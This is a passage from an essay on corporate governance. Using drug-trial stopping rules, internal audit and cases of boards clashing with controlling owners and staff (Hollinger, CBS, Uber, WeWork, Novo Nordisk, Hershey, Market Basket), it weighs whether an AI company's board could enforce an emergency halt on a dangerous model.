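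Suppose a trial will enroll 2,000 patients, and the committee looks at the results for the first 1,000, with 500 in each group. There have been 60 deaths in one group and 40 in the other, so the death rates are 12% and 8%, a difference of 4 percentage points. The standard error, a measure of how much that difference would vary by chance, is √(0.1 × 0.9 × 2/500), or about 1.9 points. The difference is therefore about 2.1 standard errors, and a difference at least that large would arise by chance about 3.5% of the time. This would be significant in an ordinary test, but under the Haybittle-Peto rule the trial would continue. With 100 deaths in total, the split would have to be about 66 to 34 before the committee considered stopping.

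If the true death rates are 12% and 8%, this caution means that about 20 more people will die in the second half of the trial than if everyone had received the better treatment. The people who set the boundary accept that risk to avoid stopping because of a fluke, and they have to weigh the two errors without knowing which one they will make.

Under guidance the US Food and Drug Administration issued in 2006, the committee only gives advice, and the company or institution running the trial makes the decision. In practice, the advice is hard to ignore. In December 2006 the committee for a trial of torcetrapib, a heart drug on which Pfizer had spent about $800 million, found that 82 patients taking it had died, compared with 51 in the other group. The committee recommended stopping, and Pfizer ended the trial and abandoned the drug. A gap that large would arise by chance a little under 1% of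 the time. That would not satisfy the Haybittle-Peto rule, but committees often accept weaker evidence of harm than of benefit.

Stopping early can also be a mistake. *Stopping Randomized Trials Early for Benefit and Estimation of Treatment Effects* (Bassler et al., 2010) compared 91 trials that stopped early because the treatment seemed to work with 424 trials that studied the same questions but did not stop early for that reason. The relative risk in the stopped trials was on average 0.71 times that in the others. For example, if the completed trials showed that a treatment cut deaths by 20%, the stopped ones would typically have shown a cut of about 43%. Some statisticians objected that this comparison exaggerates the problem, because leaving out the trials with the best results makes the remaining ones understate the benefit. But they agreed that trials stopped when their results look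 unusually good tend to overstate it. For the same reason, a board that halts a model at the first alarming test result will tend to overestimate the danger.

A strict boundary can prevent a committee from stopping a trial too early. *Be skeptical about unexpected large apparent treatment effects* (Wheatley and Clayton, 2003) describes a British leukemia trial in which an extra course of chemotherapy at first seemed to cut the odds of death by about half. Luck alone would produce such a result only 0.3% of the time. The committee let the trial continue, and the apparent benefit disappeared. Biogen, by contrast, ended two trials of the Alzheimer's drug aducanumab in March 2019 because an interim analysis predicted that they would fail. Seven months later, it announced that one of them had succeeded when more data were included. Because both trials had stopped early, scientists disagreed about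 whether the drug worked.

### What an AI company could copy

Boeing's directors learned about the danger from the person with the most reason to play it down, whereas a committee monitoring a drug trial gets its figures from a statistician who does not run the project. Everyone accepts the committee's threshold before the results come in, so the company can't easily complain that it is unfair. The members answer a narrow question about the patients in one trial, and they keep their main jobs whether the drug succeeds or fails. An AI company could give a board committee all of these advantages. For example, it could rule out releasing any model that helps novices complete more than a certain share of the steps in making a biological weapon, and have testers report the result directly to the committee.

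This would be harder than in medicine, where a trial committee counts deaths and has a comparison group. Tests of an AI model measure its behavior in a laboratory, and experts may disagree about what the results imply for the outside world. A narrow threshold also misses any danger that nobody thought of. A drug company has a strong reason to cooperate with its committee, because it needs a regulator to approve the drug and would struggle to get approval after ignoring the committee. The committee's authority therefore comes partly from the regulator. Without a similar regulator, an AI company could easily overrule a committee of the same kind.

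The board's direct channel of information may be the easiest feature to provide. In *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*, Schuett (2023) proposes that AI companies set up a team to check how well they manage their risks and report to the board, not to senior executives. Large companies in other industries commonly have such a team. Its head tells the directors how far to trust what the chief risk officer tells them about a model's dangers.

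Schuett suggests that the auditors could check whether the company is running the right safety tests, whether the people who built a model are explaining away bad results, and whether the company is keeping its own safety promises. The safety policies of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind that Schuett examined included commitments to pause if safeguards were inadequate, but the staff who judge the safeguards have strong reasons to find them adequate. Employees afraid to report a problem to their managers could take it to the auditors instead.

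Schuett concedes that internal audit slows a company down, that senior executives can capture it, and that it works only if the auditors can recognize bad practice. The last objection may be the most serious at an AI company, where few people understand the newest models and most of those who do are building them. Schuett also doubts that anyone can tell whether an audit team would have changed the outcome of OpenAI's 2023 crisis. The team could have given the directors better evidence but could not have kept the staff from revolting.

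Boeing had an internal audit group when the 737 MAX crashed. According to Zurn, the group planned a yearly review of the company's main risks, but it concentrated on production and finance. An AI company's board would have to tell its auditors to examine the models' safety, and then make time to hear what they found.

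## Boards that fought a controlling owner

Boeing had no controlling owner, so its directors could have grounded the 737 MAX without worrying that one shareholder would immediately replace them. Directors face that risk at a company where a founder, a family or a foundation has most of the votes, and most of them never oppose the owner.

Lucian Bebchuk and Assaf Hamdani argue in *Independent Directors and Controlling Shareholders* (2017) that independent directors have little incentive to oppose a controlling owner, because the owner decides who joins the board and who stays on it. Directors who oppose the owner can expect to lose their seats, while those who go along risk little, since the other shareholders have no real say over appointments. Bebchuk and Hamdani would let public investors elect some of the directors, or at least block their appointment, so that those directors also answered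 to public investors when the owner's interests conflicted with the company's.

Public fights between boards and controlling owners are probably an unrepresentative sample, because directors tend to rebel when an owner has behaved badly enough to alarm them or when they think a court will help. The record leaves out boards that gave in quietly and owners who dropped a plan after a director they respected spoke to them privately. We therefore can't use the famous cases to estimate how often boards win. They are better evidence of what each side can do and how fast, since one example is enough to prove that a move is possible.

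### Hollinger International and Conrad Black

Conrad Black built a newspaper group whose main company, Hollinger International, owned the *Chicago Sun-Times*, the *Jerusalem Post* and London's *Daily Telegraph*. Through a chain of holding companies, he controlled 72.8% of its votes with a personal economic stake of about 15%. He was also chairman and chief executive, and had chosen most of the outside directors, who included Henry Kissinger. These facts come from *Hollinger International v. Black* (2004), a Delaware Court of Chancery opinion that the judge Leo Strine wrote after a three-day trial.

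In May 2003 one of the largest outside investors demanded an inquiry into more than $70 million that Black and three other executives had received when the company sold newspapers. In response, the board formed a special committee to investigate. By November Black was at risk of losing all his posts, and he signed a contract to resign as chief executive, repay some of the money and stay on as chairman to look for a buyer for the company or its papers.

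Black then negotiated in secret with the Barclay brothers, who wanted the *Telegraph*, and agreed to sell them the holding company that held the controlling votes. In January 2004 the directors removed Black as chairman. They also prepared a "poison pill," a plan that would heavily dilute the Barclays' stake if the sale went ahead without the board's agreement.

Black responded by using written consent to adopt new bylaws. These required all the directors, including Black and his wife, to be present and agree before any important decision could be made, and they abolished the committee opposing the sale. Black had also threatened to sue some of the directors, and mentioned that he knew where two of them had personal assets that could be seized.

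Strine ruled on February 26, less than six weeks after Black announced the sale. He allowed the poison pill to stand but struck down the bylaws. They broke no statute, but Black had used them to complete a series of broken promises. The Delaware Supreme Court affirmed the decision in April 2005, according to Delaware Litigation's *Supreme Court Affirms Chancery Court in Hollinger Case* (2005). The Barclays still bought the *Telegraph* later in 2004, but they bought it from the company, so all the shareholders benefited from the price.

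Strine thought that Black could have removed the whole board by written consent in November, but chose to make a deal. By January, Black could still have replaced the directors, but that would not have ended the special committee's investigation. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American listed companies, had obtained a court order to protect the investigation. Under the order, an outside monitor would take over the committee's powers if shareholders elected new directors without the support of 80% of the existing ones.

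A regulator designing an emergency stop could arrange for control of the halt to pass to an outside monitor if an owner replaced the directors who ordered it. The owner would then gain little by replacing them, at least until the monitor had finished reviewing the model.

### CBS and National Amusements

National Amusements, the Redstone family's holding company, had about 79.6% of the votes at the broadcaster CBS and 10.3% of its equity. Shari Redstone, who effectively controlled it, wanted CBS to merge with Viacom, another company the family controlled. On May 13, 2018, a committee of five independent CBS directors decided that the merger would be bad for the other shareholders. They expected Redstone to replace them and force the merger through.

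The CBS directors planned to issue a dividend of voting shares that would have cut National Amusements' votes from about 80% to 17% without reducing its share of CBS's value. The dividend would take effect only if the Delaware courts approved it. The board was due to vote on Thursday at 5 p.m. On Monday the directors asked the Court of Chancery to stop Redstone from interfering before then. According to Kotler and McDonald (2018), in *Lessons from the CBS-NAI Dispute, Part IV*, the request would have kept National Amusements from using its rights to protect its voting control until the board had met.

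The court scheduled a hearing for 2 p.m. on Wednesday. At about 1 p.m. National Amusements announced that it had signed consents changing CBS's bylaws. A dividend would now need the approval of 90% of the directors at two meetings at least twenty business days apart. The board had 14 directors, so approval would take 13 votes, and three of the directors were National Amusements' nominees.

In *CBS Corporation, et al. v. National Amusements, Inc., et al* (2018), Delaware Court of Chancery judge Andre Bouchard refused the directors' request the next morning. He did not think their case was frivolous, partly because CBS had told investors for years that it would have an independent board. But no court had ever granted such an order, and the clearest precedent gave a controlling owner the right to act first. If Redstone later abused that power, the court could still provide a remedy.

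Bouchard recognized that this put directors in a difficult position. The same precedent says that a board should not hide a plan to dilute a controlling owner's votes from that owner, yet an owner who learns of the plan can block it before the board meets. The CBS directors voted for the dividend that Thursday anyway. The Associated Press (2018) reported that National Amusements called the vote "pure pretext" and indicated that it would block the dividend. CBS postponed its annual meeting until the courts settled the dispute.

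CBS's board and its controlling shareholder, National Amusements, settled in September 2018, when CBS's chief executive, Leslie Moonves, resigned over allegations of sexual misconduct. The board gave up the dividend that would have diluted National Amusements' votes, and several directors left. National Amusements promised not to propose a merger of CBS and Viacom for two years. The companies merged in December 2019 after their boards negotiated a deal, so the directors had delayed the merger by about a year and a half. A shareholder lawsuit over the merger later settled for $167.5 million, but the companies stayed merged.

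The two owners differed more in what they had already done than in how much power they had. Black had broken a contract he signed, while the directors who opposed Redstone thought her worst conduct was still to come. Strine cited an earlier case in which the Delaware Supreme Court let a majority owner impose very restrictive bylaws because that owner had done nothing wrong and was protecting itself from dilution.

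An owner who wants to release a powerful model would usually resemble Redstone more than Black, because wanting to sell a product isn't a breach of duty, even if the directors think the product is dangerous. The directors would have a stronger case if the owner had signed an agreement not to release models that failed certain tests, or not to replace the board during a safety review.

### Founders who needed money

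In 2017, Travis Kalanick, a founder of the ride-hailing company Uber, and his close allies held enough supervoting shares to outvote its other investors. He could also fill three board seats. In June, after months of scandals over sexual harassment and the company's conduct towards regulators, five large investors sent him a letter demanding that he resign. They held about 40% of the votes, which was not enough to force him out. Kalanick resigned as chief executive within hours but stayed on the board.

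Benchmark, one of the five investors, sued to take away the three board seats Kalanick controlled, and in September he filled two of them without warning the other directors. SoftBank, a Japanese technology group, broke the deadlock by offering to put fresh money into Uber and buy billions of dollars' worth of shares from existing holders. The directors tied the deal to changes that abolished the supervoting shares, and even Kalanick voted for them. He then sold nearly a third of his stake to SoftBank's group for about $1.4 billion. Kalanick and his allies wanted to sell their shares at a good price. Uber had plenty of cash at the time, so the threat of bankruptcy does not explain the outcome.

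Adam Neumann, the founder of the office-rental company WeWork, held a majority of the votes and could have dismissed the entire board. In August 2019 WeWork published its plans to sell shares to the public, under which each of Neumann's shares would carry 20 votes. Investors objected to the company's losses and to Neumann's power. WeWork cut the 20 votes to 10, but the sale still collapsed, and the company lost a large loan that depended on it. In September, under pressure from SoftBank, WeWork's largest backer, Neumann resigned as chief executive and accepted 3 votes per share, which ended his majority. WeWork was within weeks of running out of money when SoftBank rescued it in October. Neumann left the board as part of a deal worth up to $1.7 billion to him.

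Neither founder lost a shareholder vote. They gave way because other people had money that the company or its shareholders wanted, and both got rich by agreeing. These cases support the models in which investors who provide money in stages have more power than their votes give them.

The Uber and WeWork cases are less encouraging for a board that wants to halt an AI model. In both, the directors and investors wanted broadly the same thing, a company worth more money. If a board ordered an emergency stop, the investors would probably side with the founder, though the board might win them over if the danger also threatened their investment, for example through lawsuits or a ban. The cases also make voting control look weaker than it is, because founders who lose power attract much more attention than those who keep it through a bad year.

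### Novo Nordisk

A foundation with a charitable purpose seems a better owner for a company whose directors may need to refuse profits. Denmark has many foundation-owned companies. The best known is Novo Nordisk, which makes the obesity drug Wegovy. The Novo Nordisk Foundation controls it with 77% of the votes and about 28% of the share capital.

In 2025 Novo Nordisk was losing ground to its American rival Eli Lilly, and its shares had fallen more than 40% by October. RTÉ reported that the foundation thought the board had been too slow to recognize changes in the market. The board, led by Helge Lund, proposed adding a few directors with new skills and keeping the rest, but the foundation wanted a more extensive change.

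On October 21, Novo Nordisk (2025) announced a special shareholders' meeting and said that Lund and six other directors would not stand for election. They did not go to court or try to dilute the foundation's votes. The board said it had considered the foundation's "control of the majority of votes." The only directors to remain were four elected by employees and one whom the company did not count as independent. The same day, the Novo Nordisk Foundation (2025) proposed that its chairman, Lars Rebien Sørensen, a former chief executive of Novo Nordisk, also chair the company for two to three years.

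Other investors objected to one person holding so much power. Norway's sovereign wealth fund, the third-largest shareholder, abstained, according to Reuters' *Norway's sovereign wealth fund to abstain from Novo Nordisk board vote* (2025). It held 1.79% of the shares, too few to change the result. Shareholders elected Sørensen on November 14. BNN Bloomberg's *Novo Nordisk shareholders approve new board chair* (2025) reports that he had already pushed the old board that summer to name a new chief executive faster.

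The changes also reached the executive team. Jeppesen and Vestergaard (2026) report in *Otte udskiftninger på to år* that in November 2026 the finance director became the team's eighth member to leave or announce a departure since spring 2025. It isn't clear how many of the eight left or plan to leave because of the foundation.

The foundation won the vote 24 days after the announcement, without a lawsuit or having to prove that the directors had done anything wrong. It was not reversing an emergency stop, however, and it had a plausible complaint that the board had reacted too slowly. Whether a controlling foundation would protect a halt depends on who runs it, and the person in charge of this one had spent years running the company.

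### The Hershey Trust

An outsider with no votes overruled the controlling owner of the chocolate maker Hershey, the Milton Hershey School Trust, which funds a school for needy children in Pennsylvania. In July 2002 the trustees announced that they would sell their controlling stake so that the school's money would not depend on one company, and Hershey's shares jumped from $62.50 to $78.30.

Many people in the town of Hershey feared for their jobs, and the company's managers opposed the sale. But it was Pennsylvania's attorney general, then running for governor, who stopped it. He sued, arguing that a sale would harm the community. Philanthropy Roundtable's *Milton Hershey's Trust*, which calls the handling of the case outrageous, quotes his argument that "the public is the ultimate beneficiary of all charitable trusts." The court issued a preliminary injunction. In September the trustees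 gave up on the sale, and the shares dropped to $65 (Klick and Sitkoff 2007, *Agency Costs, Charitable Trusts, and Corporate Control*).

Klick and Sitkoff estimate that blocking the sale destroyed about $2.7 billion of shareholders' wealth. Harvard Law School's *When sweet charity became bittersweet* reports their estimate that it also left the charity bearing about $850 million in costs from poor stewardship, so the children the trust exists to help were worse off. Share prices are good evidence of what investors lost, but they don't measure what the town would have lost from a sale. A buyer might have offered a high price partly because it planned to close factories.

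The attorney general stopped the sale in about two months. That was fast enough because selling a large company takes months, whereas an AI company can release a finished model in an afternoon. Outside guardians also have motives of their own. The attorney general was running for governor and had more reason to care about voters in central Pennsylvania than about the orphans' investment returns.

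### What Danish companies show about foundation owners

Novo Nordisk and Hershey are famous because something went wrong, so they may not be typical of foundation-owned companies. Steen Thomsen of Copenhagen Business School and several colleagues have avoided this problem by studying large numbers of these companies. *The Governance of Industrial Foundations* (Børsting, Kuhn and colleagues, 2014), a study Thomsen took part in, followed Danish companies with at least 20 employees from 2003 to 2011. Each year between 230 and 319 of them had a foundation as an owner.

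In 2011, 48% of executives at foundation-owned companies had been in place for at least twelve years, compared with 42% at other companies. For directors, the figures were 50% and 41%. Børsting and colleagues conclude that turnover is lower under foundation ownership, and that when a foundation-owned company makes a loss, it becomes more likely to replace directors but not executives.

In the raw figures, turnover is higher at foundation-owned companies. At least one executive left in 15% of company-years at these companies and in 11% at the others, partly because foundation-owned companies are larger and have more executives. Relative to the average number of executives, average departures were nearly the same, at about 11% a year for foundation-owned companies and 10% for the rest. The finding of lower turnover therefore depends on how well the statistical analysis adjusts for size and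 other differences between the companies.

*Industrial Foundations as Longterm Owners* (Thomsen, Poulsen and colleagues, 2018) reports that foundation-owned companies replace managers less often, borrow less and survive longer. Supporters of foundation ownership often cite a finding from this line of research that about 60% of such companies last 40 years, compared with 10% of others. Some of that gap probably exists because founders are more likely to leave a company to a foundation if it has already done well. A later *Corrigendum* disclosed that nine foundations, including the Novo Nordisk Foundation, had helped pay for the research under an agreement that guaranteed the researchers' freedom.

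At an AI company, a foundation that is patient with executives is less likely to dismiss a chief executive who delays a model and loses sales, but it may also be slow to remove a reckless one, particularly while profits are good. If directors lose their seats after poor results while executives keep their jobs, directors who order an expensive halt have more to fear than the managers they overrule. Most of the Danish foundations also have their company's survival as a main goal, so their behavior is weak evidence about an owner who might have to put the company at risk to protect the public.

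### When Israel gave minority shareholders a veto

Bebchuk and Hamdani's proposal would give outside investors more influence over who sits on the board. Israel took a more direct approach in 2011, when a reform strengthened minority shareholders' right to veto a controlling owner's dealings with the company, including the pay of owners and their relatives who worked there as executives. Approval required a majority of the votes of shareholders with no personal interest in the deal.

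Jesse Fried, Ehud Kamar and Yishay Yafeh studied the results in *The Effect of Minority Veto Rights on Controller Pay Tunneling* (2020). "Tunneling" means moving money out of a company to its controlling owner. They found that the reform held down these executives' pay, partly without the minority having to use its veto. Some executives left their jobs or agreed to work for little or nothing, in circumstances that suggested they expected the minority to vote no.

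The reform is better evidence than any single famous fight, because it applied to many companies at once and the owners had not chosen it. But minority shareholders can easily compare pay with what other companies offer, and they gain by cutting it. They could judge the danger of an AI model only from what the company told them, and most of them would lose money if they blocked its release. A minority veto might well be less effective at preventing dangerous releases than at preventing bad pay deals. A veto over replacing the safety directors would be more useful, though investors might still vote with the owner.

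### Alphabet, Meta and xAI

Three of the largest AI developers belong to companies where one or two people hold most of the votes. Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, together held slightly more than half of Alphabet's votes, according to its 2025 proxy statement. Mark Zuckerberg held about 61% of Meta's votes with roughly 13% of its equity. Elon Musk's rocket company, SpaceX, bought xAI in February 2026. Before the purchase, Musk held nearly 80% of SpaceX's votes and about 42% of its equity, according to filings with the US communications regulator.

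A Meta or SpaceX board that halted a model against the owner's wishes would probably be in a weaker position than the CBS directors were. The CBS committee could argue that Redstone was putting the family's interests ahead of other shareholders', but investors in an AI company would mostly want the model released. SpaceX has moved its legal home from Delaware to Texas, so its directors could not count on the Delaware decisions that helped Hollinger's board. Alphabet's directors have slightly more freedom to act because neither Page nor Brin alone holds a majority of the votes, so a board with the support of one might survive the other's opposition.

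The need for outside money is a weak check on these owners too. Alphabet and Meta earn tens of billions of dollars a year, so neither Google's founders nor Zuckerberg needs an outside investor like SoftBank to keep the company going, although Meta has begun to borrow heavily for data centers. xAI has spent much more than it earned, which would make it easier for financiers to pressure, but its backers have mostly funded faster development.

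A mission in the company's documents gives little extra protection if the owner can change it. xAI started in 2023 as a Nevada public benefit corporation and had dropped that status by May 2024. By contrast, the Hershey trustees could not drop their charitable purpose, and an attorney general used it against them.

Voting control can also make an emergency stop last. If Zuckerberg decided a model was too dangerous to release, investors could not elect a board to reverse the decision. Zuckerberg would bear only about 13% of the loss in Meta's value, or $1.3 billion of a $10 billion fall, and could better afford it than almost anyone. At such a company, the chance of a lasting halt depends heavily on one person's judgment. The owner may halt a harmless model out of caution or recklessly release a dangerous one, and investors could not overrule either decision.

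Google DeepMind is the clearest example of an AI lab that tried to become independent of its owner. Google bought DeepMind, then a London start-up, in 2014. The founders asked for an ethics board as part of the deal, and in the following years they also sought legal independence. Parmy Olson reported this in the *Wall Street Journal* in May 2021, in *Google Unit DeepMind Tried—and Failed—to Win AI Autonomy From Parent*. The founders wanted a structure like those of nonprofit groups because they believed no single company should control the powerful AI they were trying to build. Under their proposal, Google would have kept paying for the research.

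In 2021, Google ended talks about giving DeepMind more independence. DeepMind's directors had no formal way to force the change, since Google owned all the shares and could replace them. They also had little financial leverage, because DeepMind had lost £477 million in 2019 and Alphabet had written off £1.1 billion that the lab owed it. The founders could have threatened to leave and take their best researchers with them, which might have worried Google more than any contract clause. Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg, two of the three founders, stayed, and in 2023 Google merged DeepMind with its other main AI lab and put Hassabis in charge of the combined lab.

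## When employees oppose the board

DeepMind's founders never tested whether their researchers would walk out with them. In 2014, the board of Market Basket, a grocery chain in New England, dismissed the chief executive, Arthur T. Demoulas. Thousands of employees walked out, and he came back as an owner. A different board dismissed him in 2025, but the staff kept working and he did not return.

### The revolt of 2014

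Two branches of the Demoulas family owned the company. In the 1990s a court awarded 50.5% of the shares to the branch led by Arthur S. Demoulas, the cousin and rival of Arthur T. Demoulas, according to *We Are Market Basket* (Ton, Kochan and Reavis, 2015). Arthur T. became chief executive in 2008 and ran the business very well, but he saw little need for a board. "There's only one boss in the company," he told the directors in 2012. In June 2014, after a relative who usually backed him switched sides, his cousin's branch replaced two directors, and the new majority fired him for refusing to meet with the board or give it information. This account comes from *DSM HoldCo, Inc. v. Demoulas* (Laster, 2026), the Delaware ruling on his second dismissal.

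Market Basket's board had two successors ready, Felicia Thornton and James Gooch, who became joint chief executives (WBUR, *Market Basket Employees Protest Labor Changes*, 2014). Employees still refused to stock the shelves. None of the company's 25,000 workers belonged to a union, and Ton and colleagues describe executives, clerks, warehouse workers and truck drivers protesting together without legal protection. Some office staff went six weeks without pay. Guilmet (2014) reported more than 10,000 workers at a single rally. Many suppliers stopped filling orders, and customers shopped elsewhere. The company fired a handful of protesters, according to CBS News' *Market Basket marks 10 years since unprecedented summer of employee protests*, but the revolt continued.

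The company's losses are harder to determine. Laster puts the lost revenue at hundreds of millions of dollars and says the company came close to bankruptcy. Market Basket's *Verified Complaint Pursuant to 8 Del. C. § 225(a)* (2025), which the later board filed in court, puts it at about $750 million "in just a few weeks." With annual revenue of $4.6 billion, the chain would normally have sold about $530 million of groceries during the six-week walkout. The board's figure must therefore include losses from before or after the walkout, or it is too high, and the board had a reason to make the walkout look expensive.

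In August the cousins agreed to sell their shares to Demoulas and his three sisters, who borrowed the $1.6 billion price. The staff could not overrule the board, but they made the company so costly to own that the majority sold. Their success also depended on having a buyer, and Demoulas's side of the family already owned nearly half the shares.

The revolt was less spontaneous than it looked. Laster found that Demoulas had asked his top lieutenant more than once whether store managers would lock the doors if the cousins fired him. Demoulas says he had nothing to do with the revolt.

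### The dismissal of 2025

After the buyout, the sisters held 61.3% of the shares, Demoulas held 28.4%, and a trust for the siblings' children held the rest. He kept running the company alone, and from 2019 the sisters used their votes to elect three outside directors. In August 2024 those directors asked him for budgets, the right to approve capital projects over $10 million, presentations from other senior managers, and a search for a successor other than his children. He made almost no progress on these requests. In January 2025 he asked each director in the boardroom whether they would fire him despite the company's results.

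That spring the directors heard from two people that Demoulas's lieutenants were telling store managers to prepare to choose sides. They also learned that Demoulas, without telling the board, had paid employees $15 million in bonuses to thank them for 2014. They hired a law firm and three public relations firms, and drafted suspension letters and press statements. One director had already asked an outsider about serving as interim chief executive. They formed a committee that left out the fourth director because they expected him to warn Demoulas.

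On May 28 the board suspended Demoulas, several of his lieutenants, two of his children and his brother-in-law, all with pay, while lawyers investigated. His side responded by publishing the directors' and sisters' contact details on a website, and some of them received death threats. Two of the suspended executives visited more than 25 company sites to rally employees, until the company obtained an injunction. But GBH News' *Latest family feud at Market Basket has customers asking what to do* (2025) reported that after eight weeks even these two had not called for a boycott. An opinion article in the *Boston Globe* called for one in August, with little apparent effect.

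The board dismissed Demoulas on September 9 and asked the Court of Chancery that day to confirm the decision was valid. Laster ruled for the directors on April 20, 2026. The chief financial officer had served as interim chief executive since September, and the company was performing well. Soon after the ruling, the board appointed a new president, Chuck Casassa, who had started as a bagger in 1976. It had not yet named a permanent chief executive, according to Food Trade News' *Market Basket Announces Management Changes* (2026).

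The ruling helps any board planning a dismissal in secret. Goodwin's *There's Only One Boss* (2026), a law firm's summary, explains that directors can remove a successful chief executive for resisting oversight. They can act on a credible risk without checking every rumor, and they can keep their plans from a colleague who is likely to leak them. They do not have to warn an executive early enough for him or her to block the vote, though they must not actively deceive anyone. But the ruling came seven months after the dismissal, and the company could have been bankrupt by then if the staff had walked out as they did in 2014.

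| | 2014 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Ownership | Cousins' branch 50.5%, Demoulas's branch the rest | Sisters 61.3%, Demoulas 28.4%, family trust 10.3% |
| Preparation | Two successors named at once | Months of planning, then a paid suspension; no interim chief executive until September |
| Staff action | Walkout of about six weeks, with a customer boycott | Stores kept running; a few suspended executives campaigned |
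| Lost sales | Hundreds of millions of dollars | None reported |
| Outcome | Majority owners sold, and Demoulas returned | Court upheld the dismissal |

### Why the staff kept working

The change in ownership is the most convincing explanation. In 2014 employees could see how Demoulas might win, because he and his sisters wanted to buy the other half of the company. In 2025 he would have had to buy out his sisters. One director had valued the company at $4.8 billion or more, which would make the sisters' shares worth about $2.9 billion. Two of the sisters said they did not intend to sell the company. The Salem News (2025) quotes Scott Latham, a business professor who had said from the start that Demoulas lacked leverage as a minority owner. Employees have little reason to give up weeks of pay for someone who probably can't come back.

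The board had also suspended the people most able to organize a walkout, and it tried to reassure everyone else. Michigan Public's *Market Basket CEO is put on leave in new spat* (2025) reports that the board promised not to change pay, benefits or profit-sharing. In 2014, by contrast, employees had feared for their bonuses. One worker told the Concord Monitor (2025) that they went into "panic mode" at the news of the suspension because a roommate had been among the part-time staff laid off during the first revolt in 2014.

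The public accusation may have mattered too. In GBH News' *Without Artie T., Market Basket executives fear a culture shift* (2025), Joseph Schmidt, an executive the board dismissed, said the allegations gave the board a way to avoid the outrage of 2014. The directors had accused Demoulas of planning a walkout, so an actual walkout would have seemed to prove them right.

Having a successor ready does not explain the difference. The 2014 board had two successors and lost, while the 2025 board went more than three months without naming even an interim chief executive. Two weeks after the suspension, Chesto (2025) reported in *What's happening inside Market Basket?* that no leader had emerged and that two headquarters workers who supported Demoulas found the office confusing and stressful.

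We can't separate the other explanations, because ownership, planning, the suspensions and the promises on pay changed at the same time. The sisters' majority also gave the directors the years they needed to prepare. We don't know whether the staff would have revolted without those preparations. Executives loyal to Demoulas denied planning a walkout, and the investigators who concluded that he had probably orchestrated one worked for the board's law firm.

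### Why AI researchers have more leverage than grocery clerks

Market Basket's employees could stop working, but no rival was offering to hire them all. Researchers at a leading AI company can threaten to leave for good. Under the exit model described earlier, this makes them more dangerous to a board.

There are few good estimates of how often employees follow a dismissed leader, but research on Wall Street suggests why leaders try to take their teams with them. Boris Groysberg, Linda-Eling Lee and Ashish Nanda (2008) followed about 1,000 star stock analysts. Those who changed employers did worse for at least five years, and the decline was sharpest for those who moved alone. If AI research depends on teams in the same way, a dismissed chief executive and the senior researchers are worth much more to a rival together than separately.

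California courts don't enforce non-compete agreements, which temporarily bar employees from joining a rival. Bruce Fallick, Charles Fleischman and James Rebitzer (2006) found that college-educated men in California's computer industry changed employers more often than those in computer clusters in other states. Outside the computer industry, Californians did not change employers more often than other Americans, so the difference can't be due to the law alone.

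Changes in the law give better evidence of how non-compete agreements affect whether employees leave. Michigan accidentally began to allow the agreements in 1985, and Matt Marx, Deborah Strumsky and Lee Fleming (2009) estimate that inventors there became about 8% less likely to change employers. After Hawaii banned them for technology workers in 2015, mobility rose by about 11%, according to Natarajan Balasubramanian and colleagues (2022). These are modest effects on people leaving one at a time. The law probably matters more when employees threaten to leave together, because a rival can't promise hundreds of people immediate jobs if they have to wait a year. Google DeepMind reportedly uses non-compete agreements of up to a year for some staff in Britain, where courts will enforce reasonable ones.

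Employees' shares complicate their threat to leave. Employees of a private company usually can't sell their shares until the company arranges a sale, so much of their pay depends on what investors think the company is worth. Suppose a researcher earns $400,000 a year and holds $3 million in unsold shares. A halt that cuts the company's value by 20% costs that person $600,000, or eighteen months' salary. OpenAI had a sale of employee shares pending when its board dismissed Altman.

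The same shares can discourage employees from leaving. Serdar Aldatmaz, Paige Ouimet and Edward Van Wesep (2018) found that fewer employees left in the years after companies gave stock options to most of their staff. But departures rose in the third year by enough to cancel out the earlier fall, which suggests the options only delayed them. Employees waiting for their shares to vest have a reason both to stay and to fight any decision that makes the shares less valuable. They lose that reason to stay if a rival offers to replace what they would give up by leaving.

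### When staff want the company to stop

Employees sometimes press for more caution than their managers want. In 2017 Google began working on Project Maven, a Pentagon program that used AI to pick out objects in drone footage. More than 4,000 employees signed a letter against it, and about a dozen resigned. In June 2018 Google said it would not renew the contract when it expired in 2019, and published principles that ruled out AI for weapons and for surveillance that violated international norms.

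The signatories were fewer than 5% of the staff at Google's parent company, whereas nearly everyone at OpenAI signed the letter demanding Altman's return. But the Google signatories were asking for much less. The contract was tiny next to Google's revenue, so dropping it cost the company little and barely affected the value of anyone's shares. Employees who campaigned to halt the company's main AI model would have to accept losing some of their own money.

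Google did not return to that contract, but it later abandoned most of the policy. In February 2025, less than seven years after promising to avoid a list of uses that included weapons, it deleted the list. In July it won a Pentagon AI contract worth up to $200 million, and in December the Pentagon made Google's Gemini models available to its staff. Google had also become much less tolerant of protest. In 2024 it fired about 50 employees after sit-ins over a cloud contract with the Israeli government.

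Protests at AI companies in 2025 and 2026 had mixed results. Microsoft employees campaigned against the company's work for the Israeli military, and Microsoft fired several of them, including some who had occupied the office of its president, Brad Smith, in August 2025. A month later, Microsoft cut off some cloud and AI services to a unit of Israel's defense ministry. The *Guardian* had reported that Israeli military intelligence was using Microsoft's cloud to store recordings of Palestinians' phone calls, and Smith credited that reporting. The employees may have helped by keeping up the pressure, but Microsoft probably wouldn't have acted without the newspaper's evidence.

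In early 2026, during a dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon, hundreds of employees at Google and OpenAI signed an open letter asking their companies not to let the military use their models for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. Within days, OpenAI reached an agreement with the Pentagon that it said respected both limits, though critics doubted that the wording would enforce them. The letter may have influenced the terms, but it did not stop the deal.

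### Whether seats on the board change decisions

Companies could give employees a formal say instead of leaving them to petition and protest. German law has long given workers at many companies seats on the supervisory board, which appoints and dismisses the top managers. *Labor in the Boardroom* (Jäger, Schoefer and Heining, 2021) studied the effects using a reform from August 1994. Before the reform, small German stock corporations had to give workers a third of the seats. The reform removed this requirement for companies with fewer than 500 employees that incorporated after that date, but kept it for older ones. The study compared companies incorporated shortly before and shortly after the reform, and checked the results against another type of company that the reform did not affect, in case the two groups differed for other reasons.

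Economists had often predicted that worker directors would push up wages and discourage investment. Jäger and colleagues found no increase in wages relative to other companies or in workers' share of profits. Companies with worker directors had more capital, in total and per worker, and outsourced less. The effect on profitability was unclear.

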